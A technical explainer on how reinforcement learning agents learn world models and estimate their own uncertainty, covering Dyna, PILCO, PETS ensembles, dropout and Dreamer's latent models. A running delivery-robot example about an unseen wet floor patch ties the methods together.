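# Uncertainty and error in the world models of reinforcement learning agents

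## World models and how agents use them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Some of these agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment, and usually the reward, from the current state and an action. The agent can use this model to predict the results of actions before taking them. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this narrow sense of the term from a broader one that includes general-purpose simulators of all sorts. This section uses the narrow sense. Because an agent learns its model from limited data, the model is always partly wrong, and the agent does best when it can tell where the errors are.

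Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along an office corridor, from a mailroom to a door at the far end. Halfway along, a leaking pipe keeps a patch of floor wet. The shortest route crosses the patch, and a slightly longer one follows a dry strip along the wall. The engineers always steered the robot around the patch while collecting training data, so the data contain no examples of how its wheels behave there.

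### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. The robot's state is its position, heading and wheel speed. An action is a motor command that lasts for one time step. The transition probabilities, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each possible next state s′ after the robot takes action a in state s. The next state is uncertain because a wheel sometimes slips a little, even on good floor. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

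Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 when it delivers a parcel and 0 at every other step. Its policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Its return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery at step 20 is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.18, and one at step 24 is worth about 7.86. The robot therefore earns a higher return by delivering sooner, although the reward function has no term for speed.

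The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The effective horizon gives a rough idea of how far ahead an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions.

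Suppose the straight route takes 20 steps and the detour 24, and that on the wet patch the robot spins and fails to deliver with probability q. The straight route is then worth (1 − q) × 8.18 and the detour 7.86. The straight route is better only if q is below about 4%, and the robot's data contain no evidence about q.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent adjusts its policy, or its estimates of the return from each state and action, directly from the rewards it has received, without trying to predict its environment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the main drawbacks of such methods. They often need a very large number of interactions, which is expensive on a physical robot, and they produce a policy for only one reward function. If the office moves its deliveries to a different door, a model-free robot has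 much to relearn, whereas a model of how the wheels respond to motor commands would still hold and only the reward would need to change.

A model-based agent works in a loop. It begins by driving around under some initial policy and recording transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. It then fits a model to the record. In the simplest version described by Gammelli and colleagues, the fit minimises the squared prediction error

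Σ ‖f_θ(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

where f_θ is the model, θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and the sum runs over the recorded transitions. With the fitted model the agent can produce imagined rollouts, trajectories made by feeding the model's predictions back into it without observing the environment. It uses these to decide how to act, and acting yields fresh transitions, on which it fits the model again.

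The sum in that formula has no term for the wet patch, so the robot's model could have zero error on every recorded transition and still predict anything for wet floor. In practice it will probably apply what it learned from dry floor, because nothing in training discourages that.

Agents can repair such gaps by collecting more data, but some agents are unable to do so. In offline reinforcement learning, the subject of the tutorial by Levine and colleagues, the agent must find the best policy it can from a fixed dataset, without any further interaction. Hospitals are one of their examples, since letting a partially trained policy treat patients could be dangerous.

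### Planning in the model at each step

An agent can use a model to plan while acting. This was the most common use when *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan, 2021) compared ways of building such models. The usual method is model-predictive control, in which the agent plans several steps ahead in the model, executes the first action or actions, observes the result, and plans again.

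The robot's planner proposes a set of candidate action sequences, each 24 steps long. It can't try every possible sequence, because even with only three possible commands per step there are more than 280 billion. To score a candidate, it feeds the robot's current state and the first action into the model, feeds the predicted next state back in with the second action, and so on to the end, adding up the discounted rewards along the way. The robot executes the first action of the highest-scoring candidate and reads its sensors, and the planner starts over from where the robot actually is.

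The strength of the method is that each new plan starts from the robot's true position, so if the robot drifts two centimetres left of the prediction, the error does not carry over into the next plan. Replanning works less well when a mistake is hard to undo. A model that treats wet floor as dry will score the straight route at 8.18 and the detour at 7.86, so the planner will send the robot across the wet floor. If the true chance of a spin is 30%, the straight route is really worth about 5.73, but the robot makes the observation that would have corrected the plan only when its wheels are already spinning. This is a mild case of model exploitation, in which a policy or plan scores well in the model because the model is wrong.

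### Training a policy on imagined experience

An agent can instead simulate experience beforehand and use it to train a policy. The classic design is Dyna, which *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) tested on small mazes. A Dyna agent alternates between real and hypothetical steps. In a real step, it acts in the world and uses the result to update its model, then its policy and value estimates. In a hypothetical step, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and updates its policy and value estimates as it would after a real step.

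Sutton's first maze was a grid of 6 by 9 squares with barriers, a start and a goal, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. He ran the agent with 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, averaging over 100 runs. With 100 hypothetical steps, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it took far longer, because it learned only the last move before the goal on its first trip and had learned nothing more by halfway through the second. The agent with planning also learned only that move directly from the first trip, but by the same point in the second it had used its model to work backwards from the goal and had a policy for much of the maze.

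These conditions made an accurate model easy to learn. The maze was small enough to store in a table, the agent always knew which square it was on, and its moves were deterministic, so one real visit was in principle enough to learn a transition correctly. Sutton acknowledged the small scale and the perfect knowledge of the state as limits on the results.

His other experiments show more about the effects of error, because he changed the maze after the agents had learned it. In one, he blocked a short path after 1,000 time steps and opened a longer one. Two variants of Dyna-Q, a version of Dyna that stores a value for each pair of state and action, found the new route after about 800 steps, while an earlier version of Dyna got almost no further reward. In the other experiment, he left the familiar long path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one of the Dyna-Q variants found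 it. That variant gave each action a bonus proportional to the square root of the number of steps since the agent had last tried it in the maze itself, rather than in its model.

The difference is whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic. An agent whose model shows an open path where there is now a wall will discover the error when it hits the wall, but if the model shows a wall where there is now an opening, the agent has no reason to go there and the error can last indefinitely. Likewise, the delivery robot will discover that its model is too optimistic about the wet patch when it tries to cross it, but if the model is too pessimistic, the robot may take the detour for as long as it operates. Sutton's bonus is a remedy, but the agent that used it earned slightly less while the maze stayed the same, because it kept leaving its route to check for changes.

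Dyna's policy is also quick to use. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes an agent that does no planning between perception and action, whereas model-predictive control has to search at every step. Dyna's best-known modern descendant is Dreamer, a series of agents that, according to Zidan and colleagues, learn complex behaviour entirely through imagination, in tasks ranging from simple control to much more varied domains. Classic Dyna makes one-step predictions from states the agent has visited, but Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rollouts of many steps, where errors can compound because each wrong prediction becomes the next input.

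### What the model predicts

World models also differ in what they take a "state" to be.

The most direct choice is to predict measured state variables, which for the robot would be position, heading and wheel speed. Lutter and colleagues trained feed-forward neural networks as dynamics models for five domains of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks, and compared planning in the learned model with planning in the simulator itself. Because the simulator is correct by definition, this comparison shows how much the model's errors affect planning. The errors can also be measured in units an engineer can interpret, such as centimetres. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the variables. If the robot has no moisture sensor, the model can represent wetness only through position.

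For an agent that sees through a camera, a single image does not show everything that matters, and most of its pixels matter very little. The agent can instead learn a latent state, a compact code that represents what it has observed so far, and predict how that code will change. Dreamer works this way, as does MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind whose model predicts only the quantities that planning needs. A latent state has no physical units, so an engineer can't check a predicted one directly against a physical measurement.

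Other models generate video. DeepMind's Genie produces interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos is meant for robots and other physical systems. Zidan and colleagues report a debate over whether OpenAI's video generator Sora counts as a world model. For a robot, the practical test is whether the generated future responds correctly to the robot's actions. A video of the robot gliding over the wet patch could look convincing even if the model got the friction wrong.

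### Two sources of uncertainty

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. The robot has crossed the dry floor thousands of times, but a wheel still occasionally slips by a few millimetres. More data will give a better estimate of how often the wheel slips and how far, but it will not remove this uncertainty. On the wet patch, the robot faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or imperfect learning and which more data can reduce. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists stochasticity and uncertainty as separate challenges in learning a model.

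The boundary depends partly on what the model has as input. If the robot had a sensor for dust, some of its "random" slips may become predictable. The two can also occur together. The robot may start out not knowing the chance of a spin on wet floor, and even after enough crossings to learn it quite precisely, it still couldn't predict whether it would spin on the next one. Learning that chance can take many crossings. If it were 4%, the break-even point from earlier, a run of crossings without a spin would have to reach 74 before its probability fell below 5%, so ten clean crossings would be very weak evidence that the true chance is lower.

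A planner can represent epistemic uncertainty by keeping many models instead of one. Gammelli and colleagues describe a planner that estimates a probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data, draws several plausible models from it, and scores each candidate plan by its average return across them. Suppose the robot's planner draws five models. All five make the same predictions about dry floor, because the data constrain them there. On the wet patch, four predict a normal crossing and one predicts a spin. The straight route now averages 6.54 against 7.86 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. This works only if at least one model predicts trouble. If all five extrapolate from dry floor in the same way, averaging them is no better than using a single model.

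Epistemic uncertainty is closely tied to coverage, which is how well the training data represents the states and actions the model has to make predictions about. The robot's data covers the dry strip well but doesn't cover the patch at all. States and actions unlike the training data are out-of-distribution, and Levine and colleagues point out that standard training gives no guarantee about the model's errors on them. They also explain that agents keep encountering them because a policy has to act differently from the behaviour in the data to improve on it, so the model has to make predictions about situations the data may not contain. In 2020, they called formally defining sufficient coverage an open problem.

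### Imagination without observation

As a robot drives, it can measure its model's error at every step by comparing the predicted position with the one its sensors report. The central difficulty in using imagined rollouts is that, while they run, the agent has no observations against which to check the model.

In Sutton's Dyna, the agent updates its policy after both real and hypothetical steps, but updates its model only after real ones. An imagined crossing of the wet patch therefore changes the policy just as a real one would, but does not correct the model. With 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, most policy updates rely on predictions that have not been checked against the environment.

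Model-predictive control narrows the gap but does not close it. The robot observes only the result of the one action it executes. It cannot check the model's predictions for the other 23 steps of the winning plan, or for steps that appeared only in rejected candidates, even though it used those predictions to choose the plan. More computing does not help either, because a million rollouts across the wet patch give a very precise estimate of the return in the model, which may still be far from the return in the corridor. Until the robot drives there, any warning of model error has to come from what it already has, such as disagreement among plausible models or a record of where its data came from.

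## Uncertainty in models that predict the state directly

A model that outputs a single next state does not indicate how far off its prediction might be. It predicts the robot's position, heading and wheel speed on the wet patch in the same form as on dry floor. For models that predict measured state variables, the main ways to add an estimate of the likely error are Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks.

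### PILCO and Gaussian processes

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) designed PILCO ("probabilistic inference for learning control") to address a problem they called model bias. Many different transition functions can fit a small dataset, and an agent that picks one of them treats its predictions as certain even where it has no data. PILCO instead averages over all the plausible functions using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that defines a probability distribution over functions.

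A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a formula for how closely the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. In PILCO an input x is a state together with an action, and the outcome y is the change in the state over one step. In one dimension, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = α² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where α² is the variance of the outcome before the model has any data, and ℓ, the length-scale, is roughly the distance over which outcomes stay similar. The prediction at a new input x\* is a Gaussian with

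mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k\*\* − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

Here K holds the kernel values for every pair of recorded inputs, k\* holds those between the new input x\* and each recorded input, k\*\* is the kernel value of x\* with itself, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The mean is a weighted sum of recorded outcomes. The variance is α² before any transitions are recorded, and transitions closer to x\* reduce it more.

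With a single recorded transition, α² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the variance is about 0.01 at the recorded input, 0.64 one length-scale away, and almost 1 three length-scales away. The mean shrinks towards zero over the same distance. Far from its data, PILCO therefore predicts that the state will stay the same, with as much uncertainty as if it had no data.

The recorded outcomes y affect the variance only through α², ℓ and σ², which PILCO fits to the data. In the corridor, this could make the model overconfident about the wet patch. The kernel has a separate length-scale for each input. On dry floor the wheels respond the same way everywhere, so the fitted length-scale for position would probably be long, say 10 metres. If the middle of the wet patch is half a metre from the nearest recorded transition, the variance there is about 0.012, barely more than at the recorded point itself. With a length-scale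 of 20 centimetres, it would be 0.998. The variance at the patch is therefore high only if the dry-floor data happen to produce a short length-scale for position.

### Carrying the variance through a rollout

After one predicted step, the state is a distribution instead of a point, and PILCO has to feed that whole distribution back into the model. The exact result is not Gaussian and has no simple formula. PILCO computes its mean and variance exactly and then continues with a Gaussian that has the same two values, an approximation called moment matching. The variance of the state after step t is

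Σₜ = Σₜ₋₁ + Σ_Δ + cov[xₜ₋₁, Δₜ] + cov[Δₜ, xₜ₋₁]

where Δₜ is the predicted change and Σ_Δ its variance. Suppose the robot's position has a variance of 0.010 m², the next change has a variance of 0.010, and each covariance is 0.002 because a robot that is further along also tends to move further in the next step. The new variance is 0.024. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, compared moment matching with an approximation that replaces the model's mean by a straight line, and found that the straight line can make the predicted distribution too narrow.

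PILCO adds up the expected cost over all the predicted distributions and adjusts the policy to reduce the total. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, explain why the variance helps. If the model is confident but wrong about a distant step, the optimiser will give up performance in the early steps, which the model predicts well, for a later gain that is not real. If the predicted distribution at the distant step is very wide, changing the policy hardly changes the expected cost there, so the optimiser adjusts the policy mainly to improve the early steps.

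Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested the method on a real cart-pole, a cart on a track with a freely swinging pendulum attached. The agent had to swing the pendulum up and balance it by pushing the cart from side to side. Starting with random pushes and no knowledge of the physics, it learned the task from 17.5 seconds of interaction. The published interaction times for seven other methods were all at least ten times as long, although the set-ups differed and some of those methods only had to balance the pendulum.

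Their most informative experiment was a repeat in simulation with the same kind of Gaussian process but without its variance. Learning failed because the first random trials contained no states near the upright position, so the model had to extrapolate there, and the planner treated the extrapolations as certain.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen describe their main results as typical runs and give no success rate for the cart-pole. *Model-based Policy Search for Partially Measurable Systems* (2021) reports success rates for a simulated cart-pole. By the fifth trial, PILCO succeeded in 42% of runs, while MC-PILCO, a successor that follows sampled trajectories instead of matching moments, succeeded in all of its runs.

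PILCO also treats uncertainty about the model much like fresh noise at every step. Suppose the model is wrong about the grip of a robot's wheels and puts the robot 1 centimetre too far along at each step. After 24 steps the error is 24 centimetres. If the errors at each step were independent, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, they would partly cancel, and the total error would have a standard deviation of only about 4.9 centimetres. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that PILCO can underestimate its uncertainty for this reason, but add that moment matching usually errs on the cautious side and that in their simulations the predicted distributions were usually not overconfident.

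Computing time also limits the method. The matrix K has a row and a column for every recorded transition, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of its size. Going from a thousand transitions to a hundred thousand increases the matrix from a million entries to ten billion, which fill 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and makes inversion take a million times as long. Moment matching adds computing time that grows with the square of the number of state variables. Gal and colleagues needed 20.7 hours to run PILCO for 40 trials of the cart-pole task, or about 1,000 transitions. The kernel also assumes smooth dynamics, which is a problem for robots because contact with an object, or the edge of a wet patch, changes the dynamics abruptly.

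### Networks that output a variance

Neural networks cope better with large datasets, because the time for one prediction does not depend on how much data went into training. An ordinary network outputs only a best guess. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used networks with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and trained them to give the recorded outcomes a high probability. For a single outcome y, the loss is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian likelihood:

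loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x) + constant

The fraction penalises errors, but less so when the predicted variance is large. The logarithm penalises large variances, so the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best variance is the average squared error at that input. If that average is 0.04, the average loss (leaving out the constant) is −0.30 for a predicted variance of 0.01, −1.11 for 0.04 and −0.79 for 0.16.

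The network thus learns how widely the recorded outcomes scatter around the mean it predicts. On dry floor, most of this scatter comes from wheel slip, which is aleatoric. The predicted variance therefore stays about the same as data accumulate, whereas a measure of the network's ignorance should shrink.

The learned variance is unconstrained on the wet patch because this loss, like the squared error, is computed only on training data, which includes no wet floor. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found that outside the training data the variance sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes grew towards infinity. They kept it roughly between the lowest and highest values found on the training data, which helped considerably. But the variance predicted on wet floor then can't be much higher than on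 the most slippery stretch of dry floor the robot has driven on.

The variance can also be misleading where data exist but are scarce. If an input has only one recorded outcome, a flexible network can match that outcome exactly, and the loss then keeps falling as the variance approaches zero. The network could therefore predict the lowest variance where it has the least data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention overfitting as a risk of this loss.

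### Ensembles and trajectory sampling

Chua and colleagues combined several such networks in a method called PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"). It trains five networks of identical design, each on its own bootstrap sample. To make a bootstrap sample from N recorded transitions, PETS draws N of them at random with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% are left out. In a small demonstration, Chua and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle of the range. The networks' predictions agreed near the data and tended to differ far from it. The robot's data have a similar gap, with well-covered floor on either side of the patch.

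To score a plan, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step of the plan, one of the networks predicts a Gaussian for each particle, and PETS randomly draws the particle's next state from it. The plan's score is the particles' average total reward. PETS uses this score in model-predictive control, and searches for good plans by sampling many action sequences, then sampling again near the best ones.

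Chua and colleagues tried two ways of assigning networks to particles. In TS∞, a particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout. In TS1, it draws a new one at random at every step. The choice can greatly change the plan's score. Suppose one network in five predicts a spin at every step on wet floor, and the crossing takes four steps. With TS∞, a fifth of the particles spin, and the straight route scores 0.8 × 8.18, or 6.54, the same average as in the earlier five-model example. With TS1, a particle crosses only if it avoids that network four times in a row. The probability of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the route scores about 3.35.

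The difference between the two methods reverses when the networks predict different steady drifts. The drifts partly cancel under TS1, as they do in PILCO, but add up under TS∞. TS∞ better suits a corridor whose physics stays the same from one step to the next, because each particle follows the same model of the physics throughout.

Chua and colleagues compared PETS with other methods on four simulated tasks: a cart-pole, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. In fewer than 100 trials on each task, PETS reached the level at which Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard model-free method, eventually settled. On the half-cheetah, it needed an eighth as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic, another model-free method, and 1/125 as many as Proximal Policy Optimization. The learning curves plot the best reward so far, averaged over ten runs, so they show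 how soon an agent first performs well but not whether it later gets worse. A Gaussian-process method did slightly better on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the other tasks.

They also tested simpler versions of the model. The full ensemble did best on every task except the cart-pole. A single network with a variance output ranked second, an ensemble of networks without one ranked third, and a single ordinary network ranked last. The method of moving particles through the rollout made much less difference. It is surprising that the single network with a variance output ranked above the ensemble without one, since it has no measure of ignorance and the tasks seem to have had little randomness. Chua and colleagues added noise to the actions only in a separate test. The variance output may also have accounted for the network's fitting errors, which would make it useful even without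 real noise.

### Splitting the variance

An ensemble's total variance divides exactly into a part for noise and a part for disagreement. Suppose there are B members, and member b predicts a Gaussian with mean μ_b and variance σ_b². Choose a member at random and draw an outcome y from its Gaussian. The variance of y is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y. For member b the average of y² is σ_b² + μ_b², so, writing μ̄ for the average of the members' means,

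Var(y) = (1/B) Σ (σ_b² + μ_b²) − μ̄²

= (1/B) Σ σ_b² + [ (1/B) Σ μ_b² − μ̄² ]

The first part is the mean of the members' variances and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The part in square brackets is the variance of the members' means, or ensemble disagreement, and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict how far the robot will travel in the next second. Their means are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 metres, and each gives a variance of 0.04 m². The means average 1.0 and their squares average 1.02, so the variance from disagreement is 1.02 − 1.0² = 0.02 m². Adding the noise variance of 0.04 m² gives a total of 0.06 m². If this split is right, more driving data from this stretch of floor could remove the disagreement but not the noise.

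Separating epistemic uncertainty from noise is useful when an agent chooses where to collect data. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, using networks that hold a probability distribution over their weights. In one problem, the noise varied across inputs and the data had gaps. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the gaps, but total uncertainty did not pick them out because it also included the noise. They then let the model choose new data points over 150 rounds. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty on two of three problems, and similar ones on the third.

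One of those problems also shows that epistemic uncertainty depends on more than the amount of nearby data. In it, a simulated agent that goes too far past one edge of a square lands back at the opposite edge. Data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, close to the edge with the jump. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the dynamics there are harder to learn, so learning them requires more data.

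### Dropout and other Bayesian approximations

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, which training updates using the data. Computing the updated distribution exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks, so researchers approximate it. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is one of the approximations that take the least computation. If an agent leaves dropout on during prediction, each random choice of units gives a slightly different network.

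Gal and colleagues replaced PILCO's Gaussian process with a neural network that used dropout. Each particle kept the same units switched off throughout a rollout, so it followed a single network, as in TS∞. On a simulated cart-pole, this version matched PILCO within 26 trials and ended with a cost about 25% lower, though it needed somewhat more trials than PILCO to learn. Dropout rates of 5% and 10% worked, but at 0% and 20% the model had still not learned the dynamics after 75 trials. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined dropout with trajectory sampling. On a pushing task, its method needed 39% fewer episodes than PETS to reach a set level of performance, though the curves in that comparison averaged only three runs.

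Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that dropout measures uncertainty about the weights, because beliefs about the weights should depend on the data and the dropout rate is often chosen in advance. The choice of approximation matters for other Bayesian neural networks too. Depeweg and colleagues found that one setting of their method split the uncertainty much as a slower reference method did, while other settings did not.

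### One Gaussian for two outcomes

All the models so far describe each next state with a Gaussian, which has a single peak. Suppose the robot slides half a metre to the left or right, with equal probability, each time it reaches the wet patch. A network trained on many such slides will predict a mean sideways displacement of zero and a standard deviation of about half a metre. The most likely outcome under this prediction is that the robot goes straight ahead, which has never happened. The robot also has a predicted chance of about 38% of ending up within 25 centimetres of the centre line.

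An ensemble does not solve this. Every member is trained on slides in both directions, so they all predict the same average and their disagreement is close to zero. The spread appears as ordinary noise around a clean crossing. Representing the two outcomes separately requires a different kind of model. Depeweg and colleagues gave their networks an extra random input, so the same state and action can lead to different outcomes. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) also trains models that can represent such outcomes separately.

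The averaging can sometimes help an agent to learn. In the cart-pole task, the pendulum is upright at an angle of 0 and again at 2π, after a full turn. Gal and colleagues found that some policies sent half of their particles to each. A Gaussian fitted to these particles has its mean at π, where the pendulum hangs straight down. That prediction is wrong, but it gives the policy a poor score, so the optimiser moved away from policies whose outcomes split in two. Such a split often comes just before a loss of control. When they let the particles keep their two-peaked distribution, the agent balanced the pole for only half a second at a time and did not improve. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) gives the related reason that moment matching smooths the policy's objective, leaving fewer local optima where the search can get stuck. The benefit may not extend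 to harder tasks, since Chua and colleagues found moment matching competitive in low-dimensional problems but unreliable on the half-cheetah.

### When the members agree and are wrong

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes ensembles as capturing epistemic uncertainty through the diversity of their members. This works only if the members differ where data is missing, and no term in the training loss encourages this. If the networks are trained only on dry floor, any disagreement about wet floor is a by-product of how each one happened to extrapolate.

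The members differ because of their data, their random starting weights, or both. Bootstrapping varies the data, but each member then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse, and that random starting weights and a random order of examples gave enough variety. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) mathematically separates the variance due to the particular data sample from the variance due to randomness in training. Members trained on the same data show only the second kind. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, argues that many of them miss the variance from the data.

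Even an estimate that includes both may not help with the wet patch. A bootstrap sample imitates a new dataset collected in the same way, and the engineers would have steered around the patch again, so all five members would still have learned only from dry floor.

The members also share their inputs and design. The robot has no moisture sensor, and in its data the wheels respond the same way at every position. Five networks could all learn to ignore position, reasonably, given that data. Each would then predict that the robot will travel 1.0 metre across the wet patch, with a variance of 0.04. Their disagreement would be zero and the total variance 0.04, less than the 0.06 in the earlier example. If the robot spins and travels only 0.2 metres, the prediction is off by four standard deviations. An ensemble of a hundred such networks would make the same mistake, and so would PILCO with a long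 length-scale for position, although it averages over infinitely many functions.

Using networks with different architectures might help, but all the networks in PETS have the same architecture. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes reliance on architectural differences as a weakness of deep ensembles, because it makes their estimates sensitive and hard to generalise. Larger networks may not help either. *Position* cites Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found that measured epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian deep learning can collapse as models grow.

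A shared error has a different effect where the training data do cover the floor. Suppose a metal strip always slows the robot by the same amount, but the networks are too simple to represent this. Their predictions are all off by a similar amount, so training increases the variance they predict there. The noise term then includes the error, even though the strip's effect is not random. *Position* reports this effect in strongly biased models, whose aleatoric estimates exceed the true noise. An agent that relied on the split would conclude that there was nothing left to learn about the strip, even though a better model could predict its effect exactly.

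High disagreement is therefore more informative than low disagreement. If five networks make clearly different predictions, most of them must be wrong. If they agree, either they had enough data to learn the right prediction or they all make the same mistake.

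## Uncertainty in world models learned from images

If the delivery robot steers by camera, its world model will usually predict a latent state, which is a learned code, instead of measured variables. The model's uncertainty is therefore a spread over values of that code rather than a margin in centimetres.

### The recurrent state-space model

The Dreamer agents use a design called the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced with an earlier agent, PlaNet. It divides the latent state into a deterministic memory h and a random part z. At each step t it has five components:

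memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

prior: p(zₜ | hₜ)

posterior: q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

decoder: p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

reward head: p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

where xₜ is the camera image. Suppose the robot is approaching the delivery door and cannot yet see whether it is open. The memory summarises what the robot has seen and done so far. From the memory alone, the prior might give a probability of 70% to values of z that stand for an open door and 30% to values that stand for a closed one. When the next image shows an open door, the posterior, which also takes the image as input, puts nearly all its probability on "open". The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and the reward head predicts the reward.

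In an imagined rollout the model receives no image, so it draws z from the prior and feeds it into the next memory. It can skip the decoder because the reward head predicts reward from the latent state alone, so imagination takes little compute. DreamerV2, the second Dreamer agent, simulates 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*).

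Hafner and colleagues tested whether PlaNet needed both parts of its latent state, the memory and the random part, on six simulated control tasks with camera images as the only input. Without the memory, performance fell on all six, because a purely random state makes it hard to retain information over many steps. The agent needs to retain information when, for example, the cart in one task moves out of the camera's view. Without the random part, the agent did not learn at all. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the tasks look random to the agent because it cannot see the full initial state, and that the noise may also give its plans a safety margin.

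### The training objective

For each recorded step, training lowers the loss

−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

The first two terms penalise the model for reconstructing the image badly and for predicting the wrong reward. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL term, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(z) ln(q(z) / p(z))

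The KL term measures the information in the new image that the model had not predicted from its memory. If the posterior probability that the door is open is 100%, the KL term is −ln of the prior probability that it is open. That is 0.36 nats (a unit of information) for a prior probability of 70%, and 3.0 nats for 5%.

Training can reduce this KL term by making the prior predict the posterior better, or by making the posterior easier to predict. Early in training, the prior is still poor and could pull the posterior towards bad predictions, so DreamerV2 adjusts the prior faster than the posterior. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which computes the KL term twice. One copy trains only the prior, with a weight of 1, and the other trains only the posterior, with a weight of 0.1. DreamerV3 also ignores each copy while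 it is below 1 nat. Otherwise the model could make its latent states trivially predictable by leaving out most of the image.

These choices affect how far an engineer can trust the prior's spread. Below 1 nat, the KL term no longer corrects the prior, so the prior's probabilities can stay somewhat wrong. Above 1 nat, the KL term still pushes the model towards predictable codes. If the sheen on the wet patch changes only a few pixels, the model can leave it out of the latent state with little penalty, and the prior can then be confident about a code that contains no information about wetness. The KL term also trains the prior to predict only one step ahead, from a latent state just corrected with an image, whereas a rollout chains many predictions without correction.

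### What the prior's spread means

The prior's spread reflects both noise in the environment, such as an occasional wheel slip, and hidden information, such as whether a distant door is open. The door's state isn't random, and a camera with a better zoom would show it, but the model can only assign probabilities to it. The two sources can't be distinguished from the prior alone, because a 70% chance of one outcome and 30% of another looks the same whether the outcome depends on chance or on a detail missing from the image.

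The spread also does not show where the agent lacks experience. The KL term, like the losses in the previous section, is computed only on recorded transitions. The robot has often seen the wet patch from the dry strip, and it has often driven straight ahead, but it has never driven straight ahead from that position with the patch in view. The prior could therefore wrongly give a clean crossing 99% probability, and the KL term would never penalize it. The other components do not show lack of experience either. DreamerV2's decoder and reward head, for instance, output only a mean and keep their variance fixed at 1.

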